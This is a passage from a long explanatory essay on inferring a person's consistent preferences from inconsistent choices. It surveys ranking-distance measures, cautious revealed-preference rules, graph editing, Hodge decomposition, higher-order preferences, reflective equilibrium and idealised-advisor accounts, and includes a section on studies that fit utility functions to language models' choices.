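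| Ranking | Choices between x and y | Choices between y and z | Choices between z and x | Total contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| z, x, y | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| x, z, y | 1 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| y, z, x | 9 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| y, x, z | 9 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| z, y, x | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |

The closest ranking is x, y, z, which contradicts nine choices. Following the majority in every pair would contradict only seven, but the result would be a cycle. Reversing the majority for z over x adds two contradictions, because she chose z six times and x four times. Reversing the majority for y over z would add six, and reversing the one for x over y would add eight.

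The stamp collector's cycle gave the observer no reason to prefer any one of three consistent rankings. Here he has a reason, because he knows how often the woman made each choice. But the answer could change if she had made a few choices differently. If she had taken z over x eight times, the rankings x, y, z and z, x, y would tie at 11 contradictions each. If she had done so nine times, z, x, y would be closest, with 10 contradictions against 12, and z would move from last place to first.

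This count is a version of Kemeny distance, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, who in 1959 measured how far apart two rankings are by counting the pairs they order differently. Election theorists use the same sum to combine many people's votes into one group ranking. The observer in effect treats the woman's choices as 30 votes, each between two candidates.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, use a count that also works for larger menus. For each choice, they count the available options that a ranking places above the one she took. Each of those options would have to swap places with the one she took to make the ranking consistent with her choice. The ranking with the lowest average number of swaps is the swaps preference, and that average is the swaps index. A choice from a pair needs at most one swap, so the woman's swaps preference is x,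 y, z and her index is 9/30, or 0.3. With pairs alone the index can't exceed 0.5, because every choice that contradicts a ranking fits the reverse ranking.

Suppose she also chooses ten times from all three options together, taking z five times, y three times and x twice. The ranking x, y, z now contradicts 17 of her 40 choices, and z, x, y contradicts 18. An older measure, proposed by Houtman and Maks in 1985, counts only the choices the observer has to discard, so it still favours x, y, z. But under that ranking, each choice of z from all three options counts as two swaps, because she passed over two better options. The swaps index therefore favours z, x, y, which has 21 swaps, over x, y, z, which has 22.

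Apesteguia and Ballester prefer their measure because choosing the worst option on a menu is a more serious error than choosing the second best. That is sensible, but the number of places between two options doesn't show how much the difference matters to the person choosing. She might be miserable with her second choice from one menu but hardly mind getting her third from another.

They also suggest trusting the closest ranking more when the index is low. But *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) points out that someone with a low index can still have cyclic majority choices. For example, a man who faces each pair ten times might choose x over y, y over z and x over z six times each. His majority choices are consistent, but the closest ranking contradicts 12 of his 30 choices, so his index is 0.4. By this measure he is less rational than the woman, whose majority choices are cyclic.

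### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a much more cautious rule that ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The woman chose each option over each of the others at least once, so the rule ranks none of them above another.

Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever the person was aiming at, so they don't try to recover the values behind them. Their rule therefore works without a theory of mistakes, and it never ranks the option someone chose below another on the same menu. They prove that any other rule with this property ranks only pairs that theirs also ranks. When a person chooses the large reward on day 0 and the small one on day 5, the rule ranks neither above the other, so the observer doesn't have to favor either day's choice.

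However, the rule gives no guidance where the person's choices are inconsistent, which is why the observer needed a method in the first place. If the woman took x over y 999 times and y over x once, the rule still wouldn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to exclude choices that he has reason to distrust, such as those she made while confused. If she had misread the question the one time she took y, he could exclude that choice and rank x above y. But he would then be judging which choices were mistakes, which he had hoped to avoid.

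The rule also needs data from larger menus. Suppose someone always takes x over y, y over z and z over x. If the observer has seen her choose only from pairs, the rule produces the same cycle. If the observer has also seen her take x from all three, the rule no longer ranks z above x, and x becomes the only option with nothing ranked above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle if the data include every finite menu.

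Apesteguia and Ballester show that the cautious rule can reverse the closest ranking. Suppose a person picks x over y 49 times, y over z 49 times, z over x once, and y once when all three are available. The ranking x, y, z contradicts only two of these 100 choices. The cautious rule puts z above x, because the person never picked x when z was available. It bases this on the two choices that included both x and z, and doesn't use the 98 that favor x over y or y over z.

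The observer can accept only what the best-fitting rankings have in common. In the woman's case, the two closest rankings, with 9 and 13 contradictions, both put x above y but place z differently. He could act on the ranking of x above y and ask her about z.

Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, use robust comparisons for a different reason. They study purchases, where the observer chooses among infinitely many continuous, increasing utility functions. They find that usually no function minimises the standard measures of error, because another always fits slightly better. They propose deriving a robust preference relation from the data instead.

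### The fewest changes to a graph

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, treats the problem as editing a graph. Each option is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means the person prefers the first. No arrow between two points means she can't compare them. A program draws every possible ranking as a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option below it. For each ranking, it counts the arrows it would have to add or delete to turn her graph into that one, and it keeps the ranking that needs the fewest changes.

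The woman's majority choices give three arrows, from x to y, y to z and z to x. Changing them to fit the ranking x, y, z takes two edits: deleting the arrow from z to x and adding one from x to z. The rankings y, z, x and z, x, y also take two edits each, so all three tie. The graph leaves out how often she made each choice, which was the observer's only reason for preferring x, y, z. He could restore that information by counting a deletion more heavily when the arrow stands for more choices.

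Checking every ranking becomes impossible as the number of options grows. Three options have 6 rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. For each ranking, niplav's program also runs a slow comparison of graphs, which it could avoid by checking each pair of options, because the options keep their names. A faster method finds the best ranking of every small group of options and uses those to rank larger groups. It considers about a million groups for twenty options, but about a million billion for fifty. No known method is fast in every case, so with many options the observer usually has to accept an approximation.

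Ties are common too. If someone prefers a to b and can't compare either with c, three rankings tie, with c at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. One of niplav's examples, with seven options and a cycle, has 49 tied rankings. In tests on graphs of up to six options, the average number of tied rankings rose from about 4 with three options to about 40 with six, but their share of all possible rankings fell from about 66% to 6%. The tests covered every possible graph of up to four options and random samples of larger ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often real people's preferences would produce ties.

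If the program stops at the first of several tied rankings, its answer depends on the order in which the options were listed. It is better for it to return all of them, as a second version of niplav's program does, and to keep only the comparisons they share. In the example with c, all three rankings put a above b. But the three rankings that tie for the woman's cycle have no comparison in common, so the observer would need to count her choices or ask her.

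*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav's longer treatment, also considers Hodge decomposition, a technique that separates the part of a set of preferences that scores can explain from the part that goes round in a circle. The woman prefers x to y by a margin of 8 choices (9 − 1), y to z by 6 and z to x by 2. The best-fitting score for each option is the sum of its margins divided by three:

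x: (8 − 2)/3 = 2

y: (6 − 8)/3 ≈ −0.67

z: (2 − 6)/3 ≈ −1.33

These scores need only simple arithmetic and again give x, y, z as the closest ranking, but that ranking describes her preferences poorly. The scores predict that she prefers x to y by 2.67 rather than 8, y to z by 0.67 rather than 6, and x to z by 3.33, although she leaned towards z. A circular preference for x over y, y over z and z over x, of 5.33 each, makes up the difference. The scores account for 18% of the sum of the squared margins, and the cycle accounts for 82%.

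Neither graph edits nor scores handle gambles properly. The Allais chooser prefers A to B and D to C. These two separate arrows can't form a cycle, so niplav's program would correct nothing. Her preferences conflict only because independence connects the two choices, and niplav found no satisfactory way to represent such connections. Apesteguia and Ballester's count can include them if the observer considers only rankings that a utility function could produce. But reversing either preference contradicts one of her two choices, so the closest rankings tie, and the observer still has to decide which choice to revise, as Savage did.

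### When enough data would reveal a true ranking

Whether the closest ranking is the person's true one depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds the true ranking if, for any two options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse, counting all the menus that contain both. If she also faces every possible menu, no other ranking fits her choices equally well.

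Someone who is noisily rational meets this condition, as does someone who usually takes the best option but occasionally slips, or someone who chooses carelessly when care takes too much effort. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) applies the theorem to people who choose partly on impulse and partly by deliberation. If their choices meet a condition the paper calls Consistency, people who deliberate more have a lower swaps index.

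The condition fails if the person tends to overlook good options. A man may like a quiet restaurant best but rarely remember it exists, so he usually eats elsewhere, and the closest ranking will place it too low. The condition also fails for a smoker who wishes she could quit, because she chooses the worse option every day.

The woman's choices don't meet the condition under any ranking, because under each one she took the worse option more often in at least one pair. But ten choices per pair is a small sample. If her true ranking is x, y, z and she takes x over z 60% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that she will take x four times or fewer in ten choices. In 100 choices, she would almost never take x 40 times or fewer. More data could therefore show whether her majority cycle was due to chance.

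Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study the harder case of unlimited options, such as all the gambles over a set of prizes. An experimenter offers someone randomly drawn pairs, and picks the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. The person may make mistakes, and the experimenter needn't know how often, as long as she is always more likely to take the option she prefers. Chambers and colleagues prove that, as the choices accumulate, the estimate approaches her true preference if some further conditions hold:

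- Her true preference is among those the experimenter considers.
- The random pairs can come from any part of the range of options, and she is almost never indifferent between the two.
- None of the preferences under consideration has a broad region of indifference. Close to any two options there must be two others that the person strictly ranks.
- The set of preferences under consideration is closed, which means that preferences in the set can't get closer and closer to one outside it.

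The conditions about indifference are needed because a person who is indifferent between options might choose any of them. Without them, a ranking that treats every option as equally good would fit every possible set of choices.

Chambers and colleagues also show that more data is needed when the candidates are more similar. Suppose the true preference predicts 80% of her choices. Their result suggests that ruling out a rival that predicts 79% could take about four times as many choices as ruling out one that predicts 78%, because the gap is half as large. This holds only if the set of candidates isn't too varied, but the set of preferences that fit expected utility meets this condition.

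The theorem assumes that the person has a true preference that the experimenter can find, but not that this preference is transitive. If he considers only consistent rankings, he will always end up with one, even if a preference with cycles would fit her choices better. So he should compare how well each fits before he concludes that her true preference was a consistent ranking.

Even a correct ranking may not be enough if he wants to know how strongly she prefers one option to another. In *Recovering Utility* (2023), the same three economists show that utility functions fitted to larger and larger sets of choices can fail to approach the function that produced those choices, even if, in theory, only one function can represent her preferences. They prove that this problem does not arise in many standard theories of choice under uncertainty if the options pay money and people always prefer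 more of it.

### How much to put down to noise

An observer who compares a ranking with a cycle has to decide how many errors he is willing to assume. The economist Robin Hanson discusses a similar decision in ethics in *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), where he compares the search for moral principles to drawing a curve through scattered points. A complicated curve can pass closer to the points, but if the measurements are noisy, many of its bends will only reflect errors. Hanson concludes that the less reliable our moral intuitions are, the simpler the principles we should fit to them.

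The woman's choices show why. The ranking x, y, z contradicts nine of them, while a real preference for x over y, y over z and z over x would contradict seven. Suppose she makes a mistake in each choice with probability e. Her choices are then

((1 − e)/e)²

times as likely if she has the cyclic preference, because it requires two fewer mistakes.

| Chance of a mistake | How many times likelier the choices are under the cycle |
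|---|---|
| 10% | 81 |
| 30% | 5.4 |
| 40% | 2.25 |

Suppose the observer initially thought she was ten times as likely to have the ranking as the cycle. After seeing her choices, he should think the cycle is more likely if he expects mistakes in 10% of choices, but the ranking is still more likely if he expects them in 30% or 40%. Two observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same choices because they disagree about how often she makes mistakes.

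In the blog post *Minimal Morality*, Hanson argues that moral intuitions are very noisy, since they change with how a question is put and differ between people and cultures. He therefore trusts only the simplest pattern he can find in them, which is that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else minds. He says this comes close to the economist's standard of efficiency. The principle doesn't help with someone whose preferences conflict, because it assumes we know what she wants.

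The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that a simple model can predict better than a complicated one when data are noisy, even if the truth is complicated. But he thought people have enough moral intuitions to support more than a few short principles. He also feared that anyone who adopted such principles would make elaborate errors forcing real cases to fit them. He suggested judging a new case by the average verdict on the most similar known cases, which doesn't assume any overall pattern. In his view, written laws do something like this when they require similar cases to have similar outcomes.

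Hanson replied that other people can more easily learn a simple principle and check whether someone is following it. Another reader objected that past cases are no help when none of them resembles the new one. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that new kinds of cases require a model of what underlies the judgements. For everyday decisions, then, an observer may do well to copy what the person chose in similar situations, without building a ranking. The observer needs a ranking, or a deeper model, when the person faces unfamiliar options.

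### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) gave a model 25 budgeting decisions in each of several areas and scored its consistency by how much the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The model's choices were largely consistent, but its scores depended on the wording of the decisions.

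Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility function to the choices, allowing for random variation. Larger models' choices fitted the function better and contained fewer cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems as they become more capable, including values that nobody intended, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

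Part of this consistency may come from the method. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, the average is an even split, which the utility function represents as indifference. This is a reasonable way to remove the effect of order, but it makes a model that ignores the content of the questions look the same as one that values both outcomes equally.

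In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences language models express about cultural questions change considerably with the format of the question. They warn that small decisions about method can determine the result of such tests. If a model takes x over y nine times out of ten under one wording and once out of ten under another, each set of answers may still fit its own utility function very well. Pooling the answers would make the model look indifferent between x and y, though it wasn't under either wording.

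The dispute was still open in 2026, when researchers using language models to compare answers were still reporting cyclic verdicts, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A fairer test would fit the function to choices made under one set of wordings, then check whether it predicts the model's choices under other wordings and in tasks where the model acts instead of answering questions. Until a function passes that test, it is safer to treat it as a summary of the model's answers to particular questions than as a description of the model's values.

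### Why the closest ranking may keep the mistakes

All these methods favor the choices that are most common or easiest to fit together, but neither property shows that a choice was right. The ranking x, y, z discards all six of the woman's choices of z over x. Suppose she made those six a day in advance, and the four choices of x over z on impulse. If the observer sets the impulsive choices aside, the rankings z, x, y and x, y, z each contradict nine of the remaining choices. If one of her choices of y over z was also impulsive, setting it aside makes z, x, y the closest ranking, and z moves from last to first without any new choices.

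More data won't help if her mistakes all go the same way, as the smoker's do. A ranking could then contradict very few of her choices and still be a poor guide to what she values.

Besides closeness, Hanson considers where a moral intuition came from. He distrusts one that seems to be an accident of history, or that serves its holder's interests in a way she doesn't recognise. These signs don't depend on how well the intuition fits with the others, so they can count against a majority of intuitions. They are also normative assumptions, and someone proud of her traditions might reject the first.

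One reader of *Minimal Morality* objected that nobody can speak of errors without a standard of accuracy. If the woman has no true ranking, the nine choices that the ranking x, y, z contradicts aren't errors. The observer can show her those nine choices and ask whether she would take any of them back. If she stands by the six choices of z over x, he has no grounds for calling them mistakes just because another ranking contradicts fewer choices.

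## Using higher-order preferences and idealised reflection to settle conflicts

If a person stands by two conflicting preferences, neither is a slip, and counting her choices won't show which should take priority. The observer can still ask what she thinks of the preferences themselves, or try to work out what she would prefer if she knew more and had thought for longer.

### Wanting not to want something

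A higher-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker may want to smoke but wish she didn't want to. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that such a wish can show which desire a person identifies with. He described two drug addicts who have the same craving and take the drug whenever they can, but one hates his addiction and the other is glad of it. Someone who saw only how often they took the drug couldn't tell them apart, yet a cure would help the first man and take away something the second wants to keep.

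Endorsement is an attractive way to decide which desire counts because the person, not the observer, sets the standard. It could also help with the woman who chose the large reward on day 0 and the small one on day 5. If even on day 5, with the small reward in front of her, she wishes she were less impatient, the observer has a reason to side with her earlier choice.

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should take priority. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself so decisively to one of her desires that no question remains about her higher-order desires. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't made up her mind.

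Some higher-order preferences also deserve less trust than the desires they reject. A gay man brought up to be ashamed of himself may want not to be attracted to men, but his attraction is surely a better guide to his values than his shame. A smoker may say she wants to quit only because people expect smokers to say so. The observer has to ask where the wish came from and whether the person would still have it without the social pressure.

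### Who decides what counts as consistent

Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal values, argues that higher-order preferences also determine whether there is a conflict at all. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose seems bound to waste money on taxis, but the trips make sense if she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends her weekends in San Jose. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the simpler example of someone who wants oranges only if he has been eating apples all week.

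An observer can rewrite any inconsistent preferences in this way, by making them depend on the time or the circumstances, so he can't use consistency to judge whether the impatient woman made a mistake on day 5. Armstrong thinks that depends on whether she wants to keep the pattern. His own favourite film, for example, changes with his mood. He wouldn't want to lose his changes of mood, but he would like more control over them and might get rid of the worst ones.

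Under Broome's rule for redescribing options, the observer has to judge which differences are worth caring about. Armstrong leaves that judgement to the person. If the woman who dislikes taking the last apple in her own kitchen is happy to have that dislike, it is part of what she values. If she finds it a nuisance, the observer has some reason to discount it.

Armstrong also shows what goes wrong if the observer decides for her. Suppose she wants some company each week but not too much. The observer could call this an error and conclude that she either wants company or doesn't, or he could accept it as it stands. He could also treat company as a means to feeling connected, which something else might supply. If he treats every desire as an error, she will have hardly any values left. If he accepts every desire, each passing mood becomes a value. If he treats every desire as a means, he might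 replace her friends with a drug that makes her feel connected.

### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI would do most of the inference, while people would supply the assumptions and the method of combining the preferences.

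The inputs are what Armstrong calls partial preferences. Each one compares situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The person makes this comparison in her head, so the AI would need evidence about how she thinks as well as what she does. Armstrong accepts that treating these mental comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption. To find preferences she isn't currently thinking about, the AI would work out how she would answer hypothetical questions that are too short to change her mind. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly she holds it.

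The AI would then combine them in roughly this order:

1. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations she has never considered. A fear of being mugged, for example, might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
2. It puts the preferences on a common scale, and gives less weight to those about very unfamiliar situations.
3. It combines her higher-order preferences, and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about.
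4. It adds up the reweighted preferences to get a utility function.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the process as working from the top level down, with a procedure that can change after each level. A person's preference for giving simple values more weight would therefore affect how the AI combines everything below it. Few preferences disappear completely, because the AI adds them together instead of choosing between them. Armstrong suggests, for example, that an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent games online.

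Higher-order preferences don't automatically override lower-order ones. Suppose the smoker's desire to smoke has a weight of 0.6 and her concern for her health a weight of 0.3. Her wish not to want to smoke has a weight of 0.5, which the AI subtracts from her desire to smoke. That leaves 0.1, which is less than the weight of her concern for her health, so she should quit. But suppose she also dislikes being someone who polices her own pleasures, with a weight of 0.4. The AI starts with this highest-order preference and subtracts it from her wish not to want to smoke, which falls to 0.1. Her desire to smoke then falls only to 0.5, which still outweighs her concern for her health, so she should carry on smoking.

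This works only if her preferences have a top level. Two higher-order preferences might oppose each other, or one might oppose itself. Armstrong's earlier scheme, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, avoids such circles by going through the values in every possible order, with each value affecting only those after it, and averaging the results. The smoker's desire to smoke ends up at 0.6 in half of the orders, 0.1 in a third and 0.5 in a sixth, which averages about 0.42. On that average she should keep smoking, though she would quit under some of the individual orders. Averaging guarantees the AI an answer but doesn't give her a reason to accept it.

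Armstrong aims for a result good enough to avoid disaster, and he distrusts elegant theories because they tend to leave out much of what people value. His method would correct a person's factual errors. If she wants to date a man because she wrongly thinks he would make her happy, the AI would count her wish to be happy and steer her away from him. The method would not correct her character, so a cruel person would get a cruel utility function. Armstrong also says that the AI would construct this function rather than discover it.

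*New year, new research agenda post* also proposes using people's higher-order preferences about how an AI should model them. These preferences might settle whether the AI should treat the smoker's craving as a value or a symptom.

### Reflective equilibrium and idealised selves

Philosophers have proposed procedures that let people change their minds more than Armstrong's does. Nelson Goodman described one in 1955 as a way of justifying rules of logic, and John Rawls later applied it to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less credible, and she repeats this until no conflicts remain. In the broader version, she also considers rival theories and the arguments for them.

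Full-information accounts look instead at what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Arneson's ideally considered preferences are one example. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. The smoker might picture the damage to her lungs each time she reaches for a cigarette. Brandt counts her craving as rational if it would survive this treatment, and as irrational otherwise.

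In 1986 Peter Railton described a person's good as what an adviser would want that person to want in their actual position, rather than what the adviser would want for itself. The adviser is the same person with full information and no failures of reasoning or imagination. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. The fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead.

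Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up closer together. The AI should then act where those predicted wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but an observer can apply the same idea to one person by looking for what she would want no matter how her reflection went.

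| Method | What changes | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order preference | Nothing, or only the desires she rejects | What she endorses now |
| Reflective equilibrium | Her judgements and her principles | A set of judgements and principles without conflicts |
| Brandt | How vividly she has the facts in mind | The desires that survive |
| Railton | The knowledge and reasoning of an imagined adviser | What the adviser would want her to want as she is |
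| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and shared history | The wishes that agree |

### Three judgements that can't all be right

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a man, Giovanni, who makes three moral judgements. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit (the pond judgement). He thinks it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child (the shop judgement). He also sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases (the parity judgement).

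Any two of these three judgements are compatible but rule out the third. If Giovanni accepts whichever two he compares first and then revises the third to fit, his conclusion depends on which pair he started with.

| Judgements he compares first | What they imply | What he gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pond and parity | He should donate the price of the suit. | Shop |
| Pond and shop | The two cases must differ in some way that matters. | Parity |
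| Shop and parity | He may let the child drown. | Pond |

As with the stamp collector's three rankings, consistency isn't enough to decide between these end points. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the parity judgement if he had to choose. An observer who relies on what Giovanni endorses now can therefore pick an end point, though Giovanni might choose differently next year.

Reflective equilibrium requires more care than the table indicates, because Giovanni can return to a judgement he has dropped. Suppose he rates his confidence at 9 out of 10 for the pond judgement, 6 for the shop judgement and 5 for the parity judgement, and always drops the weakest. A good argument that distance doesn't matter would raise parity to 7, so he would drop the shop judgement instead. If he then worked out how much a lifetime of such donations would cost him, the shop judgement would rise to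 8 and he would drop parity again.

If he settles the matter at once, he drops the shop judgement when he hears the argument first and parity when he works out the cost first. But if he waits until he has done both, the ratings are 9, 8 and 7, and he drops parity in either order. He can therefore make the outcome depend less on the order by keeping all three judgements under review until he has heard everything.

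This works only if each experience has the same effect whenever it comes. If Giovanni hears the argument first, he may start donating, make friends who also donate and find the cost easy to bear. Working out the cost afterwards would then do little to support the shop judgement, and he would still drop that judgement.

Brandt and Railton would ask whether Giovanni would want to buy the suit or donate the money. He may want to donate if he vividly imagines the distant child, but want the suit if he vividly imagines everything he would have to give up. Brandt's test requires him to consider both sets of facts but doesn't specify the order. Railton's adviser knows all the facts but still has to decide how much Giovanni's pleasures should count against a stranger's life.

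Coherent extrapolated volition gives a partial answer. If Giovanni would still judge that he should rescue the drowning child after nearly any way of reflecting, an AI acting for him should rescue the child. If his judgement about buying the suit would depend on how he reflected, the AI should leave that purchase to him.

### Improving step by step into someone else

Armstrong is sceptical of following a person's reflection wherever it leads. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), he imagines that he wishes he were more altruistic and is able to make himself so. The next version of him cares about all humans equally and wants to care more about animals. The one after that sees no sharp line between humans and animals, and a later one sees none between creatures that can feel and other living things. Viruses blur the line between living and non-living things, so he comes to value art and beauty too,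 and eventually every object. The last version notices that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve whatever is left.

Each version becomes what the one before wanted to be, yet the original Armstrong is horrified by the last one. Armstrong concludes that his present values should prevail if they conflict badly with those he would reach by reflection. In the discussion, Yudkowsky said he would show the AI this sequence as an example of what not to do. He then imagined the AI asking which step was the first wrong one and what rule forbids it. Another reader answered that he would need to be smarter to know, and that making him smarter would require a rule about which improvements are safe.

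Several readers thought the reasoning in the story was poor. For instance, deciding to value all worthwhile things doesn't settle which things are worthwhile, and a more intelligent Armstrong should notice this. Another reader compared Armstrong to an eighteenth-century man who refuses rights to black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man would be right that the argument led there, but that wouldn't be a good reason to reject it.

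Both are good replies, but neither gives the observer a way to tell a mistake from an improvement. Another reader suggested a test in which the AI predicts where a change would lead and makes it only if the person as she is now accepts the result. This would prevent the last Armstrong from existing but, as that reader pointed out, it would also prevent a committed racist from ever changing his mind. He proposed letting values move two or three steps beyond what the person accepts today. This limits the damage, though the number of steps is arbitrary.

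Another reader observed that reflective equilibrium is more cautious than extrapolation because it lets people revise the wish to be more altruistic as well as the values that wish would change. They can therefore resolve a conflict with fewer changes overall. If Armstrong's concern for animals led him towards destroying all life, he could give up the principle behind it.

### An idealised self who is too different

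Becoming fully informed would take far more than reading widely, and Carlsmith imagines the fully informed version of himself as a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate machines that compute something he can't understand. When he leans towards creating a world of happy puppies instead, it tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became that being, but he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone mad.

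David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. To compare the lives open to someone, her idealised self would have to know what each is like to live. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community may be not knowing about the alternatives, and an idealised self that knows them all can't experience that. It could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but it would eventually have to remember them all, and nothing guarantees that it would then see them from one stable point of view. Sobel also suggested that an idealised self might see an ordinary human life as we see life with severe brain damage, and think the person better off dead.

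In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that taking in the information idealised reflection requires would change a person's character. Someone timid might have to become bold to appreciate what a bold life is like. She may therefore have no reason to accept the verdict of the person she would become, even if that person makes no mistakes.

Railton's account has a partial reply, because the adviser has to consider what she would want if she were about to take the ordinary person's place. This stops her from recommending things that suit only her own strange tastes. The fully informed Lonnie, for example, recommends liquids that he doesn't need himself. But an adviser who despises the person's ordinary life may still give bad advice.

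A better reply may be to idealise less. Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself, which can travel anywhere and see how his actions affect other people, but is hardly more intelligent than he is. He trusts it partly because he can understand it. One reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed making small improvements to a person, each approved by the previous version of that person. The reader thought this would work well for urgent and obvious problems, such as having no time to think, but that harder questions about which improvements are best would soon return. An adviser that is similar to the person keeps her trust, but is also likely to share more of her conflicts.

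### People with few higher-order preferences

Methods that rely on endorsement work only if people have views about which of their own preferences they endorse. Many people have seldom considered this, and even more have no view on how an AI should combine their values. When two of a person's values clash, she may decide by how she feels that day or by what her friends think, rather than by any principle.

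Armstrong's default method can still produce a utility function for her. But it contains choices that he admits are arbitrary, so the designers' judgement decides whatever hers leaves open. A commenter on *A theory of human values* worried that using people's own higher-order preferences in this way would fix their values permanently before anyone understood how to reason well about such questions. The commenter was less worried about applying the scheme to a professional moral philosopher.

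The AI could ask the person which preference she endorses, or predict what she would say if she thought about it. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* uses the example of someone who has never considered liposuction. She will be against it if she first hears of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but not if she first hears of it as an efficient way to lose weight. Armstrong proposes averaging over the ways she might come to a view without interference from the AI. He hasn't yet defined which ways those are, and the result depends on that definition.

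The average may also match no view she would ever hold. If half of these histories would leave her firmly against liposuction and half indifferent, the AI would treat her as mildly against it. She will probably end up feeling one way or the other, and the AI will then be acting on preferences slightly different from hers. Some people would also reject any answer simply because a machine had told them what they really wanted. Armstrong suggests involving the person in the process, which might make her more willing to accept the result.

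### When the choice moves up a level

These methods can settle a conflict that depends on a mistaken belief, if correcting the belief leaves only one sensible response. Lonnie's thirst meets this condition, but many cases don't. Armstrong describes someone who eats pork and opposes liposuction because he thinks that humans have souls and pigs don't. If he stops believing in souls, he might decide that pigs matter too and give up pork, decide that liposuction is fine, or keep both views and defend them as natural and traditional.

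A clear higher-order preference can also settle a conflict, provided the person still has it when the desire is strong, it isn't the product of shame or pressure, and she has no opposing preference of similar strength. Agreement between different ways of reflecting can settle a conflict too. Carlsmith points out that none of his plausible idealised selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake even if those selves disagree about much else.

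In the remaining cases, someone has to choose the method of reflection, and that choice can decide the outcome. Carlsmith considers three ways to justify the choice. The first is to find a method that is best for everyone, whatever they value. But if Hume's followers are right that facts can't tell someone what to want for its own sake, then knowing all the facts won't tell her either.

She could instead use the method she favours now. But she may be as torn about methods as she is about everything else, and the method she favours may be a bad one. Or she could use the method she would favour after reflecting, but she would first have to choose a way of reflecting. Using a method might also lead her to approve of it, but that isn't enough to justify it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

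Carlsmith asks whether someone who considers herself an altruist should read a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but turns its readers into egoists. She regards the novel as a form of brainwashing before reading it, but will think afterwards that it enlightened her. A preference about which books should influence her could settle the matter, but she would need some reason to trust that preference over the one she would have after reading.

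She might hope that every good method leads to the same result. Armstrong warns that if very different starting values all lead to a few end points, the method may be determining the result more than the values are. Another reader of his story replied that there may be few satisfactory end points. Agreement is therefore more reassuring if the methods are very different and the result still reflects what was distinctive about her at the start.

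Carlsmith concludes that it is best to treat idealised selves as advisers whom a person can choose to follow or ignore. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be a monster, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. If Carlsmith is right, an observer can show Giovanni the lives he would lead if he gave up the shop judgement or the parity judgement, and describe how each version of him would defend its choice. But if Giovanni then picks one, the observer shouldn't tell him that he had wanted it all along.

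## Is there a consistent set of values underneath to recover?

Giovanni may have had no settled view about the suit. The methods described so far can produce a consistent ranking for almost anyone, but they don't show that the person already had it. Whether they did is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one kind of choice to another.

### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

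Preference purification is economists' term for reconstructing the preferences a person would have had without errors of reasoning. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler rely on it in *Nudge* (2008), where they argue that policies should make people better off by their own judgement. If the way options are presented changes what people choose, Sunstein and Thaler go by what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

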